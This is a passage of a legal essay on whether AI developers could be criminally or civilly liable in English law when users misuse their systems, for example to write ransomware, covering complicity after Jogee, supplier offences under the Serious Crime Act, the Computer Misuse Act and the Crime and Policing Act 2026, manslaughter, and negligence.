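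The decision also protected people who had never joined in a crime A. According to Dyson, over about twenty years courts had let the foresight standard spread from joint ventures to complicity in general. By the end, an ordinary helper could be guilty just for foreseeing that the other person might commit a crime. The foresight rule would not have covered the company in version 1, but this looser version of the ordinary rules might have, so ending the looser version was probably the more important change for suppliers.

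### The accessory and the killer

The judges also objected that the foresight rule made it easier to convict the accessory than the killer, which even the rule's defenders had admitted was odd. They said that murder already has a fairly low mental threshold, because it does not require an intention to kill, and that the rule set a still lower one for the accessory. The court thought this had made the law of murder too wide and the law of manslaughter too narrow. It agreed with Sir John Smith that the rule resembled "constructive crime", in which a person is guilty of a serious offence even though he had only the state of mind required for a lesser one.

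Dyson makes a similar objection to Simester's defence of the foresight rule. He compares the rule to the felony murder rule, under which someone who caused a death while committing a serious crime could be guilty of murder even if the death was an accident. Parliament abolished the felony murder rule in 1957. The comparison is not exact, because the foresight rule required the accessory to have thought of the killing. But under both rules, guilt of one crime made up for a missing intention to commit another.

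Under a foresight standard, a developer could be guilty of an offence with a less culpable state of mind than the person who commits it must have. An extortionist has to intend to extort money, but the developer would be guilty of his offence because it realised that a stranger might use its system to do so. A developer could also be guilty of fraud without deceiving anyone or wanting anyone to be deceived.

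A related argument concerns fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should reflect what the offender did wrong. The Supreme Court said that the judges who made and approved the foresight rule had never considered why the accessory should be called a murderer when the lesser crime of manslaughter was available. Likewise, it would be misleading to call a company an extortionist if it had built filters to stop people using its system for extortion.

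The court was also worried about fair sentencing, but this concern applies less strongly to developers. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, so a judge can distinguish between offenders only by setting different minimum terms. Dyson gives these as 25 years for Hirsi and 18 for Jogee before the appeal. A judge has much more freedom when sentencing for extortion. A company cannot go to prison, and a small fine could reflect its lesser blame, although it would still have a conviction for extortion.

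### Protecting the public

Lord Hutton argued that an accomplice has time to think. The Supreme Court replied that the killer had also had time, when he chose whether to go armed. In ransomware cases the company and the extortionist differ little in this respect, because an extortionist plans his crime and may spend weeks on it. The company's months of deliberation may well make it more blameworthy, but they do not justify applying a lower mental threshold to it than to him.

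Dyson notes that Lord Hutton also thought foresight was a simpler and more workable test for juries. But the Supreme Court found that in practice the rule had continually caused difficulty for trial judges and had led to many appeals.

The court's remark that nobody had shown the law before 1984 to be inadequate is harder to apply to AI. English courts had dealt with violent groups for centuries, so the lack of evidence that the older law had failed was informative. Courts have no comparable experience with AI developers, so a lack of such evidence is less informative there. People who want a harsher rule for developers should still give some reason to think it would prevent crime.

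### What a jury must now decide

The restated test requires an intention to assist or encourage the crime, but the accessory does not need to know exactly which crime the principal will commit. The UK Supreme Court approved a case about a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force, a paramilitary group, who guided a carload of men to a country inn. He knew they would attack it but not whether they would use guns, fire or a bomb. They used a bomb, and he was guilty because bombing was within the range of crimes he intended to help with. Similarly, the company in version 3 would not have to know how its customer's ransomware would work.

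The hardest part of the test is conditional intention. Judges have traditionally asked juries whether crime B was within the scope of the plan, meaning whether the defendant agreed, openly or tacitly, that the principal would commit it if the occasion arose.

Under the foresight rule, a case could depend on whether the defendant knew about a knife, as English's did. Such knowledge is now only evidence of what he intended, although it may be overwhelming. The court saw little further use for the argument that the principal did something "fundamentally different". Someone who joined in an attack can now escape all liability for a death only if the killer did something so overwhelming and unforeseeable that it made the other person's part in the attack irrelevant.

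The company in version 1 does not conditionally intend to help extortionists. A prosecutor might argue that it does, because it released the assistant knowing that it would write ransomware for any extortionist who got past the filters, but this shows only foresight. Bank robbers intend to shoot if they meet resistance because shooting helps them get the money. Extortion does not help the company achieve anything it wants, except perhaps one more subscription, and the company has spent money trying to prevent it.

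Conditional intention could matter more in version 3 if the customer went on to attack the firm's owner. The company's advertisements are good evidence that it meant to help people extort money with software, but very weak evidence that it meant to help anybody commit violence. If the law required an intention to assist, the company would probably not be guilty of the attack, though it could be under the foresight rule.

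### How sure must the helper be?

Dyson points out that when the court restated the test, it explained what the accessory must intend but not how sure he must be that the principal will commit a crime. He imagines a helper who thinks the other person might use his help to do any of 99 lawful things, or one unlawful thing. The helper might even intend the other person to have a guilty mind if he does the unlawful thing. Dyson doubts that the helper is as culpable as the principal if the principal chooses the crime. He would prefer to require that the helper knew, or at least believed, that the principal would commit it.

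The coding assistant is an extreme version of this example. The company would think the chance of any particular customer using the assistant lawfully was far above 99 per cent, but with several million customers it can still be almost certain that somebody will use it unlawfully. Dyson's proposal would protect the company if the belief had to be about a particular customer.

Ormerod and Laird mostly approved of the decision in the legal magazine *Counsel* in 2016, but in the title of another article they asked whether it was the start of a legal saga rather than the end of one. One could reply to their concern about how much foresight a jury needs to infer intention that no fixed amount would make sense, because the strength of the inference depends on the other evidence. If some level of foresight automatically established intention, the old rule would still apply at that level. But without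 a fixed amount, defendants, including companies, are left unsure whether they are liable.

### Neutral tools

Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, made a similar argument about software developers in a speech to the cryptocurrency industry in Wyoming in August 2025. The department published the speech as *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*. He said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that developers of neutral tools should not generally be responsible for other people's misuse of them. In his view, a person aids and abets a crime only if he specifically intends to help somebody commit it, and if a third party misuses a tool, prosecutors should prosecute that third party.

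Part of Galeotti's argument was about fair notice. He said that criminal laws must make clear in advance what is illegal, and that the department would not use indictments to make new law. This is a good reason to be wary of convicting developers on foresight. Any company that releases a widely useful system foresees some misuse, and would struggle to work out how much foreseen misuse makes a release criminal. Convicting only those who took an unreasonable risk would help somewhat, but a company might not find out what was reasonable until its trial.

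Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for legal practitioners, applies Galeotti's remarks to generative AI, although he was not talking about AI. It notes that he called the law "technology neutral" and concludes that the department seemed less likely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent. However, a prosecutor's speech does not bind a court or a later administration.

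His assurances also had limits. He said prosecutors would not bring new charges against software developers under one part of a money transmission law, but only if the software was truly decentralised, did nothing but automate transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of users' assets. The coding assistant is different, because the company runs it and can close accounts. If control matters in the same way for AI, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has a better claim to this kind of protection than one that runs a service.

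Calling a tool "neutral" also does little to determine whether its developer is complicit. The coding assistant in version 2 works the same way for everyone, but the company knowingly provides it to an extortionist. Galeotti protected only developers without criminal intent, and his principle does not determine whether the company has that intent. According to Just Security, aiding and abetting in American law typically requires the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and the company has no such purpose. English law does not require the helper to want the crime to happen, so the company would face a greater risk of liability there.

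### The manslaughter fallback

Sir Robin Cooke feared that, without the foresight rule, an armed robber might escape the consequences of a killing by his partner. The UK Supreme Court replied that the robber would still be guilty of manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The intention rule therefore seemed to pose little risk to the public, since a participant who did not intend serious harm would usually still be convicted of homicide.

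This fallback applies only if somebody has died and the defendant was a party to an unlawful act that carried an obvious risk of some harm to a person.

Suppose the ransomware in version 1 spreads to a hospital and a patient dies because the equipment stops working. The company's own act, releasing a coding assistant, was lawful. The extortionist's act was unlawful, but the company was a party to it only if the company intended to assist it. If the prosecution cannot prove that intention, it cannot convict the company as an accessory to extortion or of this form of manslaughter.

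The fallback might work against the company in version 3, and it is more useful there than against the other two companies. But that company intended to assist extortion, so the intention rule already covers it. To use the fallback, the prosecution would still have to show that the extortion carried an obvious risk of harm to a person, not only to the victim's files and finances.

Unlawful act manslaughter requires a death, and most crimes committed with a coding assistant will be about money or data. Gross negligence manslaughter does not need an unlawful act, but it also requires a death. Dyson points out that some areas of English law have a series of lesser offences, so that a person with a less guilty mind is still guilty of something. But nothing requires the law to provide these offences, and where they exist they are rarely well graded. English law has no crime of carelessly assisting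 extortion, for example.

A robber's accomplice who escapes a murder conviction still goes to prison for the robbery and perhaps for manslaughter. If the company in version 1 is not an accessory, it may not be guilty of anything. The intention rule therefore leaves a larger gap in criminal liability for developers than for the people the judges had in mind. An argument for the rule fails for developers if it assumes that the rule has almost no drawbacks.

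But the gap does not make the company more like an extortionist. The court left accomplices who lacked the intention for murder liable for a lesser offence. If a careless developer deserves punishment and no lesser offence covers it, the natural response is for Parliament to create one. Until it does, some companies may escape punishment they deserve.

### Old convictions

The Supreme Court did not want its ruling to overturn thirty years of convictions. Someone convicted under the old rule who had missed the deadline for appealing needed exceptional permission from the Court of Appeal, and had to show "substantial injustice", not just that the law had changed. The judges cited the precedent of a man convicted of dangerous driving before a later case established that the offence required fault. The Court of Appeal had refused to let him appeal late because so many other drivers could have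 done the same.

Ormerod and Laird wondered how this would apply to a prisoner whom a properly directed jury would have convicted of manslaughter. He would be serving a much longer sentence than he should, and would be labelled a murderer for life. They suspected that the Court of Appeal might still find no substantial injustice, to avoid a large number of appeals.

In *R v Johnson*, later in 2016, the Court of Appeal said that it would mainly consider how strong the case was that the new law would have made a difference. This is hard to show when a jury has already found that the defendant foresaw a murderous attack and carried on. In *R v Crilly* (2018), the court quashed a murder conviction under this test for the first time. Crilly had taken part in a burglary in which another man punched an elderly householder, who died.

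### Did anything change?

*Joint Enterprise* (Tuv, Mills and Waller, 2026) found no sign that *Jogee* had led to the fall in group prosecutions that many people hoped for. In Home Office records on murder and manslaughter cases, the number of secondary suspects prosecuted stayed broadly the same after 2016. Murder convictions of these suspects outnumbered manslaughter convictions in every year examined except 2016/17, immediately after the ruling. The ratio of murder to manslaughter convictions then returned to about its earlier level.

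They also found that before 2016, secondary suspects prosecuted for murder were convicted of homicide about as often as of a lesser offence. Afterwards, homicide convictions were much more common than lesser ones, the opposite of the change reformers had wanted. Tuv and colleagues think the ruling is unlikely to have caused this.

The researchers acknowledge that the figures have a serious limitation. Home Office records name one suspect in each case as the principal and classify everybody else as secondary, whatever they did. If three men all stabbed the victim, two of them count as secondary suspects, although the law would treat all three as principals. The foresight rule made no difference to such suspects, so counting them as secondary could hide a real change among accessories. The researchers also worked closely with a group that campaigns against joint enterprise convictions, though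 the data are official.

Better data exist only from April 2024, when prosecutors in England and Wales began flagging joint enterprise homicide and attempted homicide cases nationally. The Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS Joint Enterprise National Monitoring Scheme 2024/5* (2025) covered 168 completed cases with 511 defendants. Prosecutors treated 356 of the defendants as principals and 155 as secondary parties, so the mental element for accessories was relevant to about three in ten. The conviction rate was 81.5 per cent, close to the 83.1 per cent for all crime, but the service did not give separate rates for principals and accessories.

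The Howard League, a penal reform charity, reported in September 2026 that the following year's figures were 188 cases and 538 defendants. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Joint Enterprise* reports that an earlier pilot counted 680 defendants in 190 cases, but the pilot included cases still in progress. None of these figures can show what happened in 2016.

### What juries infer

The figures fit several explanations. Juries may infer intention wherever they would previously have found foresight. Perhaps most people convicted under the old rule did intend serious harm, so the new rule would not have helped them. Prosecutors may also have adapted by presenting a defendant's presence as encouragement. Juries do not give reasons, and statistics on outcomes cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

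Tuv and colleagues describe a recent London trial that shows how such an inference works. A 20-year-old had stabbed a young man to death in the street. Prosecutors also charged two 15-year-olds with murder, alleging that they knew about the knife and were there to back him up. The evidence included short phone calls of unknown content and silent camera footage of the boys on their bicycles. The jury acquitted both boys and convicted the 20-year-old of manslaughter.

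In another case, from the north of England, the prosecution first said that a man of twenty had assisted a fatal stabbing by distracting the victim's friends. After camera footage showed that the stabbing had happened before he reached the fight, the prosecution said instead that he had encouraged the attack. The jury acquitted him, but he had already spent six months in prison awaiting trial. The researchers chose both cases to illustrate their concerns, and both ended in acquittals, so they cannot show how often juries make the inference. They do show that juries sometimes refuse to make it, and that a defendant can suffer a good deal before a jury reaches its verdict.

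When there is little evidence of intention, assumptions about the defendant can take its place. Black people made up 25.2 per cent of defendants in the Crown Prosecution Service figures for 2024–25 and 4 per cent of the population, although ethnicity was unknown for nearly a fifth of defendants. Tuv and colleagues think this disparity is partly due to how officials interpret friendships and "gang" connections.

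Foresight should be weaker evidence of intention against an AI developer than against a man who joins an armed group late at night expecting violence. There may be few innocent explanations for his presence, but a company that releases a coding assistant has an obvious one, which is that it wants to sell software to programmers. A jury would usually also have the company's emails, test results and safety spending records. But if juries tend to treat foresight as intention, a company that thoroughly documents how criminals could misuse its product will give prosecutors much of their case.

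### Proposals for reform

By spring 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had called for evidence on complicity as part of its review of homicide. A separate Westminster Commission on Joint Enterprise was at work, and the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice had referred two joint enterprise cases to the Court of Appeal. In a House of Lords debate that February, Lord Garnier called for Parliament to settle the law by statute.

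Tuv and colleagues propose a separate sentencing framework in which being a secondary party would formally count in the offender's favour. The share of secondary suspects convicted of manslaughter who received prison terms of more than ten years, excluding life sentences, rose from 7 per cent in 2012 to 42 per cent in 2022, so a manslaughter conviction is now a less lenient outcome than it was. Tuv and colleagues also want prosecutors to set out each defendant's conduct, role and intention before bringing a group homicide case. The Crown Prosecution Service now requires a panel to review every joint enterprise homicide case, but the panel meets after the decision to charge.

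Their other proposal concerns the conduct element, which *Jogee* left largely unchanged. They would convict an accessory only if he had made a material contribution to the offence. They were thinking of people on the edge of a street fight, but the change could also affect suppliers. At present a company has no defence merely because its help made no difference. Depending on how Parliament defined a material contribution, a developer might be able to argue that the extortionist could easily have got the same code elsewhere.

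## The case for separate offences for suppliers of tools

Under either complicity rule, a developer is guilty of the user's crime or, in most cases, of nothing. Parliament could instead make the supplier's conduct a separate offence, with its own name and mental element. The company in version 2 would then be guilty of knowingly helping an extortionist, and a jury would not have to decide whether it was also guilty of extortion.

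English law already has several offences for suppliers of tools, and in 2026 Parliament added two that cover AI tools. The offences differ a good deal in what the supplier must have known or intended.

### Helping with a crime that may never happen

Nobody can be an accessory to a crime that no one commits. If police arrest an extortionist before he attacks anyone, a company that helped him is not an accessory to extortion. Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 fills this gap with three offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply whether or not the crime takes place. They replaced the common law offence of incitement, which covered encouragement but not practical help.

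Section 44 resembles the intention rule. It applies to a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. The judges in *Jogee* cited this provision to show that Parliament also distinguished between intention and foresight. Strictly, its text states only that foreseeability is not enough, but according to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, foresight is not enough either.

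Section 45 goes further and applies to a person who believes that the offence will be committed and that his act will help, even if he wants neither. Section 46 covers a person who believes that at least one of several offences will be committed but does not know which. For example, a software supplier might be sure that a customer will either steal a rival's data or lock its files, but not know which.

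The Act therefore supports *Jogee*, but it supports separate offences at least as well. Parliament thought that knowingly helping a criminal deserved punishment even without an intention to help, and it punished such help without making the helper guilty of the criminal's own offence.

Requiring belief is stricter than the foresight rule, because the helper must think that the crime will happen, not just that it might. But the belief can be conditional, so it is enough that he thinks the other person will commit the crime if, for example, the victim refuses to pay.

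The Act addresses the complaint about unfair labels better than the complaint about unfair sentences. These offences have less serious names, but someone convicted under section 44 or 45 faces the same maximum penalty as for the crime they helped with. For murder, a life sentence is available but not mandatory.

### The defence of acting reasonably

Section 45 could apply to many ordinary businesses, so the defence in section 50 is important. A defendant is not guilty if he proves that his conduct was reasonable in the circumstances he knew about, or in those he reasonably believed to exist. The court must consider how serious the expected offence was, and any purpose or authority the defendant claims for what he did. According to the explanatory notes, this list is not exhaustive, so a court could presumably also consider a developer's filters.

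In version 1, the company is almost certain that some user will commit extortion. If a belief about an unidentified stranger is enough, releasing the assistant meets the terms of section 45, and the company has to rely on the defence in section 50. That defence is close to the unreasonable-risk test that a court might use to extend the foresight rule, and the company would probably succeed for the same reasons.

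Unlike that extension, section 50 is already law, and a company that could not prove the defence would be guilty of assisting extortion, not of extortion itself. The company would also have to prove that it acted reasonably, whereas for most offences the prosecution would have to prove that it did not.

Section 45 fits version 2 best. The staff know a particular customer is an extortionist and presumably believe he will carry on. Keeping his account open would be hard to justify unless, say, the police had asked the company to do so while they traced him. A prosecutor could use section 45 even after the extortion had happened, and would not have to prove that the company intended to help.

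The company in version 3 commits the section 44 offence even if no extortionist replies, probably as soon as it posts its advertisements.

Whether a developer can be prosecuted could depend, oddly, on where it is established. The Act covers people anywhere in the world who know or believe that the crime might take place in England or Wales. But it restricts prosecutions of online service providers established in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Prosecutors can proceed against them only if this is necessary and proportionate for public policy, and the service harms public policy or seriously threatens to. If a coding assistant counts as an online service of this kind, a company in Dublin has a protection that one in London or San Francisco lacks.

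### Software that is likely to be used for hacking

Parliament has also created offences for particular kinds of tool, including hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, added in 2006, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an "article" intending that someone will use it for computer misuse, such as breaking into a computer or deliberately disrupting one. It is also an offence to supply or offer to supply an article believing it is "likely to be used" in this way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

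"Likely" is a lower standard than section 45's "will", and the Act does not define it. The lack of a definition is a serious problem for a product with millions of users, because somebody will almost certainly misuse it, though any particular customer is very unlikely to. The company in version 1 commits a crime by releasing its assistant if "likely" refers to misuse by anyone, but plainly does not if it refers to misuse by a particular customer.

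The Crown Prosecution Service has tried to deal with this in its guidance on computer misuse. It reminds prosecutors that criminals can use the same programs that a legitimate security industry makes to test computer systems. Under the guidance, prosecutors should ask whether the maker developed the program mainly for crime, whether it is on general sale through legitimate channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. They should also consider how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether the suspect sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly.

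A prosecutor who followed this guidance would not prosecute the company in version 1. The guidance also tells prosecutors to establish criminal intent when software has both lawful and unlawful uses. The "likely to be used" offence does not require intent, so a developer is safer under the guidance than under the Act.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a hosted AI system. An "article" includes a program or electronic data. A downloadable model fits this description, but a customer of the coding assistant receives only access to a service and the code it writes. In version 2, a prosecutor might argue that each piece of ransomware is an article that the company supplies to a man it knows to be an extortionist. That argument seems reasonable, although Parliament can hardly have had such a case in mind in 2006. In version 3, the company's intent would make it guilty if the court accepted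 that it had supplied or offered an article.

### AI models made to produce child abuse images

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 avoids this difficulty because its new offences apply to any "thing", including a service. One of them concerns AI models that offenders have altered to produce sexual images of children. These models were previously legal, even though making or possessing the images was already a crime. The government's *child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images or on a particular child's likeness, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered one webpage linking to models that reproduced 128 named victims.

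Under section 72 of the Act, a person commits an offence by making or adapting something "for use" in producing these images or in helping somebody to produce them. Possessing or supplying something made or adapted for that use is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented to or connived in it is also guilty.

The section does not state a mental element for making or adapting a model, though "for use" implies some purpose. For possession and supply, the burden is on the defendant to prove that he did not know what the model was for and had no cause to suspect it. A supplier who deliberately ignored obvious signs would fail this test, and one who was only careless might fail it too.

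According to the official text of Part 5 of the Act, the offence was still not in force in late August 2026. The versions for Northern Ireland and Scotland, in sections 73 and 74, were not in force either.

The government's factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The Act has no general exemption for developers, but a general-purpose image model falls outside the offence because nobody made or adapted it to produce abuse images, even if its developer is quite sure that some users will try. Parliament has therefore made liability depend on the tool's purpose, which leaves the developer's foresight of misuse largely irrelevant.

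This line is clear, but it can be too generous to suppliers. If Parliament copied the offence word for word for ransomware, the company in version 2 would escape liability because it supplies an ordinary coding assistant, even though it knows what this customer does with it. The company in version 3 might also escape if it had changed only its advertising and not its software.

### What a reasonable person would think the tool is for

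The same Act contains a broader offence about "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into fake intimate images. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of such images. The maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was made, adapted, supplied or offered for that use. In their *Letter to Lord Davies* (2026), the ministers Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt said the offence would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots.

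The standard is objective, but it is not quite foreseeability. The jury must decide what a reasonable person would think the tool was for, not whether that person would expect somebody to misuse it. A reasonable person would expect some misuse of a popular image generator, but might still think its developer supplies it for making ordinary pictures.

The developer also has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to create intimate images of others without their consent. This gives companies a good reason to test their products, because the results can help to show that they took the problem seriously. Under section 45 of the 2007 Act, or under a rule based on foresight, test results instead help to show what the company knew. The objective standard also makes it less important to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's.

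A ransomware offence with this wording would deal with all three versions fairly well. Few people would think that the company in version 1 supplied its assistant for writing ransomware, and if a court disagreed, the filters would help the company show that it had taken all reasonable steps. In version 2, a jury could find that once the staff knew, the company was supplying this one customer for that use. The company could not claim to have taken all reasonable steps, because it had left his account open. In version 3, the advertisements would prove that the company supplied its assistant for that use.

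The weakness is that a company can commit the offence without realising what its product is for. That may be acceptable for nudification tools, whose purpose is seldom in doubt. It would be harsher for software with many uses, because reasonable people may disagree about its purpose and a company might not learn until its trial that it had committed the offence.

### When misuse causes a death

Gross negligence manslaughter has the lowest mental threshold of the serious offences that might apply to a developer, because the defendant does not need to have intended or foreseen harm. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and a reasonable person must have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death. The breach must have caused the death and been so bad that it deserves to be a crime.

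Only an individual, such as an executive, can commit this offence. A company would instead be charged with corporate manslaughter under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. That charge also requires a death and a gross breach of a duty of care, and it depends heavily on how senior managers ran the business.

Suppose again that the extortionist's ransomware spreads to a hospital and a patient dies. The prosecution would first have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. The patient had never dealt with the company, and the duty comes from the civil law of negligence, which seldom makes people responsible for harm that strangers deliberately cause.

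The prosecution would then have to prove causation, even though the extortionist chose to attack. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the defendant's manslaughter conviction because the other man was an adult who had made a free and informed choice. The case concerned unlawful act manslaughter, but the same reasoning would seem to protect a developer whose user freely decides to commit a crime.

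One answer is that some duties exist to guard against what other people may choose to do. If a prison officer carelessly leaves a violent prisoner alone with a weak one, it would be strange for the officer to rely on the attacker's free choice as a defence. But this answer works only if the developer has such a duty. The argument is stronger in version 2, where the company knew about the attacker and could have stopped serving him, than in version 1.

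A test based on actual knowledge could also discourage safety testing. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, so she missed the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she actually knew, not from what a proper examination would have shown her. By the same reasoning, an executive who never ordered safety tests might be harder to convict than one who ordered them and ignored the results.

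### Are the offences too vague?

The 2007 Act is hard to follow. The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called its offences "tortuous", a word it took from the Court of Appeal. One provision lets the prosecution prove part of its case by showing what the defendant's state of mind would have been if he had committed the crime himself, and the jury has to assume that he was able to commit it. It is not obvious how a jury would apply this to a software company.

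But a complicated offence can still be clear enough to be lawful. In 2011 two men accused of supplying chemicals for diluting illegal drugs argued that section 46 was so uncertain that it breached Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be reasonably clear. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, according to *R v (1) Omar Sadique (2) Zakir Hussain* (2011), a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association. The chemicals also had lawful uses, so the case is a fairly close precedent for suppliers of software.

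Vagueness is also a weaker objection to some of these offences than to others. A company can easily tell whether it has built a model for producing child abuse images, but less easily whether a general-purpose program is "likely" to be used for hacking. The uncertainty in section 50 matters less because the word "reasonable" there can only lead to an acquittal, though that might not be very reassuring to a company planning a release.

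### Security research and testing

People who defend computers often need the same tools as people who attack them. A researcher who writes a program to demonstrate a flaw may well believe that criminals will copy it. Section 3A has no defence for research, so a cautious researcher might keep the program private, and the flaw might go unrepaired for longer.

The law on child abuse images shows that this is a real danger. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reported that developers could not test whether their models would produce these images, because creating or possessing one was a crime even during a test. The offences therefore prevented checks that might have made the models safer.

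Parliament responded by letting ministers authorise suitable organisations, including AI developers, to carry out such tests. The 2026 Act also protects people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, under both the abuse image offence and the nudification offence. The objection therefore applies mainly to badly drafted offences. However, an independent researcher who finds a dangerous model by chance may lack the time or standing that a large developer has to apply for authorisation and wait for it.

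### Relying on prosecutors

Broad offences are tolerable partly because prosecutors rarely use them against respectable businesses. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on hacking tools may reassure the company in version 1, but prosecutors can revise it without Parliament's approval. The government's assurance about AI developers and abuse images does not bind a court. For nudification tools, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is expressly non-statutory guidance for the police.

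Defenders of these offences can reply that prosecutors have discretion under any law, including the law of complicity. A prosecutor who can charge a company only with extortion has to choose between a very serious charge and none, while a lesser offence provides a third option. That is a fair answer to people who prefer the complicity rules, but it does not justify leaving the important protections out of the Act. If the government does not want section 3A to catch developers of software with many lawful uses, it could ask Parliament to add a defence like the one in section 50.

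## The case for leaving foreseeable misuse to civil law and regulation

A company that ignores obvious misuse of its product may deserve to pay for the damage but not to be convicted of a user's crime, such as extortion. On this view, what a developer should have foreseen matters for compensation and safety regulation, while guilt for a user's crime depends on intention. Civil courts are used to asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A company gains little under this standard by refusing to test its product, because a court can treat it as having foreseen whatever sensible testing would have revealed. A victim who sues also only has to show that the facts are more likely than not, which is a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor must meet.

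However, civil courts are more reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong than this suggests. Negligence liability usually requires foreseeable harm, but foreseeability alone is seldom enough.

### Paying for someone else's wrong

Like gross negligence manslaughter, an ordinary negligence claim requires a duty of care and a breach that caused the harm. When a third party has deliberately done the damage, the duty is usually the hardest element to establish.

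In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a retailer had bought a disused cinema in Dunfermline, Scotland, and left it empty before demolition. Intruders started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings, but the House of Lords rejected the neighbours' claims. Lord Goff said that people have no general duty to stop others from deliberately causing damage, even if they could foresee it. Thieves sometimes get into a house through the empty one next door, and he did not want every owner to have to protect the neighbours from burglary.

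Lord Goff recognised some exceptions. One applies to a person who has taken on responsibility for protecting somebody. In a 1948 case, a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and he had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took. Another applies to someone who carelessly creates a source of danger that other people are likely to set off. Lord Goff's example was a man who stores fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, where mischievous boys play with them and burn down the house next door.

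Giving a dangerous thing to someone who could foreseeably misuse it can also be negligent. In *Attorney General of the British Virgin Islands v Hartwell* (2004), a police officer took a police revolver to a bar and opened fire, wounding a tourist. The Privy Council held that the police had to compensate the tourist because they had given the officer access to the gun despite signs that he might be violent.

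*AI liability*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, cites a more adventurous case from 2021. A shipbroker had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably end up in one of Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the broker had created a source of danger and owed a duty of care, so it allowed the claim to continue without deciding it.

The company in version 2 resembles the police in the revolver case because it keeps providing its assistant to a man it knows is dangerous. In version 1 the company has no reason to suspect the extortionist, and nearly all its customers are harmless, so a court would be less likely to find a duty.

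Even in version 2, the small firm might struggle to recover its money. English courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as a ransom payment or a week without business. The firm would also usually have to show that it would have avoided the loss if the company had taken proper care. If the extortionist could easily have got the same ransomware elsewhere, the claim might fail. An accessory to a crime seems to have no such defence, so in this respect civil liability is narrower than criminal liability.

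### The Taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement does not bind the courts, but it is likely to be influential because very few AI cases have reached them. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the statement concerns people who did not set out to cause harm. It therefore has little bearing on a company like the one in version 3.

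Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) compares AI developers to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some people will use its knives for violence, but it is not generally liable for the injuries because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Similarly, an AI developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system. The statement makes exceptions for AI that was "obviously dangerous" and for a developer that could and should have prevented the misuse.

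According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it would also take more extreme circumstances under the statement to make the developer of a more general system liable. One reason is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that a victim may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. This approach would probably protect the company in version 1, but the company in version 2 fits the exception for developers that should have prevented the misuse, because it could have closed the account.

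The argument from generality is weaker when the developer has already found the misuse. The company in version 1 can foresee ransomware without imagining every possible use of its assistant, because its testers produced some. The statement partly allows for this. A&O Shearman reports that, according to the statement, it is "not impossible" for a developer to be liable if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm, but such cases are likely to be rare.

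A&O Shearman also doubts the comparison with knives, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats generality as a reason to give developers wider duties of care, arguing that the most powerful general-purpose models can be dangerous because of their capabilities, whatever their intended use. Generality makes any one misuse harder to predict, but it also increases the number of possible misuses. A court that considered only the difficulty of prediction would be most lenient towards developers of the systems that could do the most harm.

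The statement is much stricter about autonomous systems. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability therefore matters much more to liability when an AI agent attacks a firm on its own than when an extortionist tells it to.

The statement suggests that a company that issues software updates to address risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage safety work. A&O Shearman thinks companies will probably still have stronger reasons to issue updates, since a company that withholds them makes harm more likely and will look careless if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway.

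### Accessories in civil law

Civil law also requires more than foreseeability before it holds someone liable for helping with another person's wrong. In 1988 the House of Lords considered a twin-deck tape recorder that the electronics company Amstrad had advertised for its ability to copy cassettes. Amstrad knew that buyers were likely to copy music illegally. The record industry's claim failed because Amstrad had given buyers the power to copy but had not joined them in any plan to do so, and the buyers chose what to copy.

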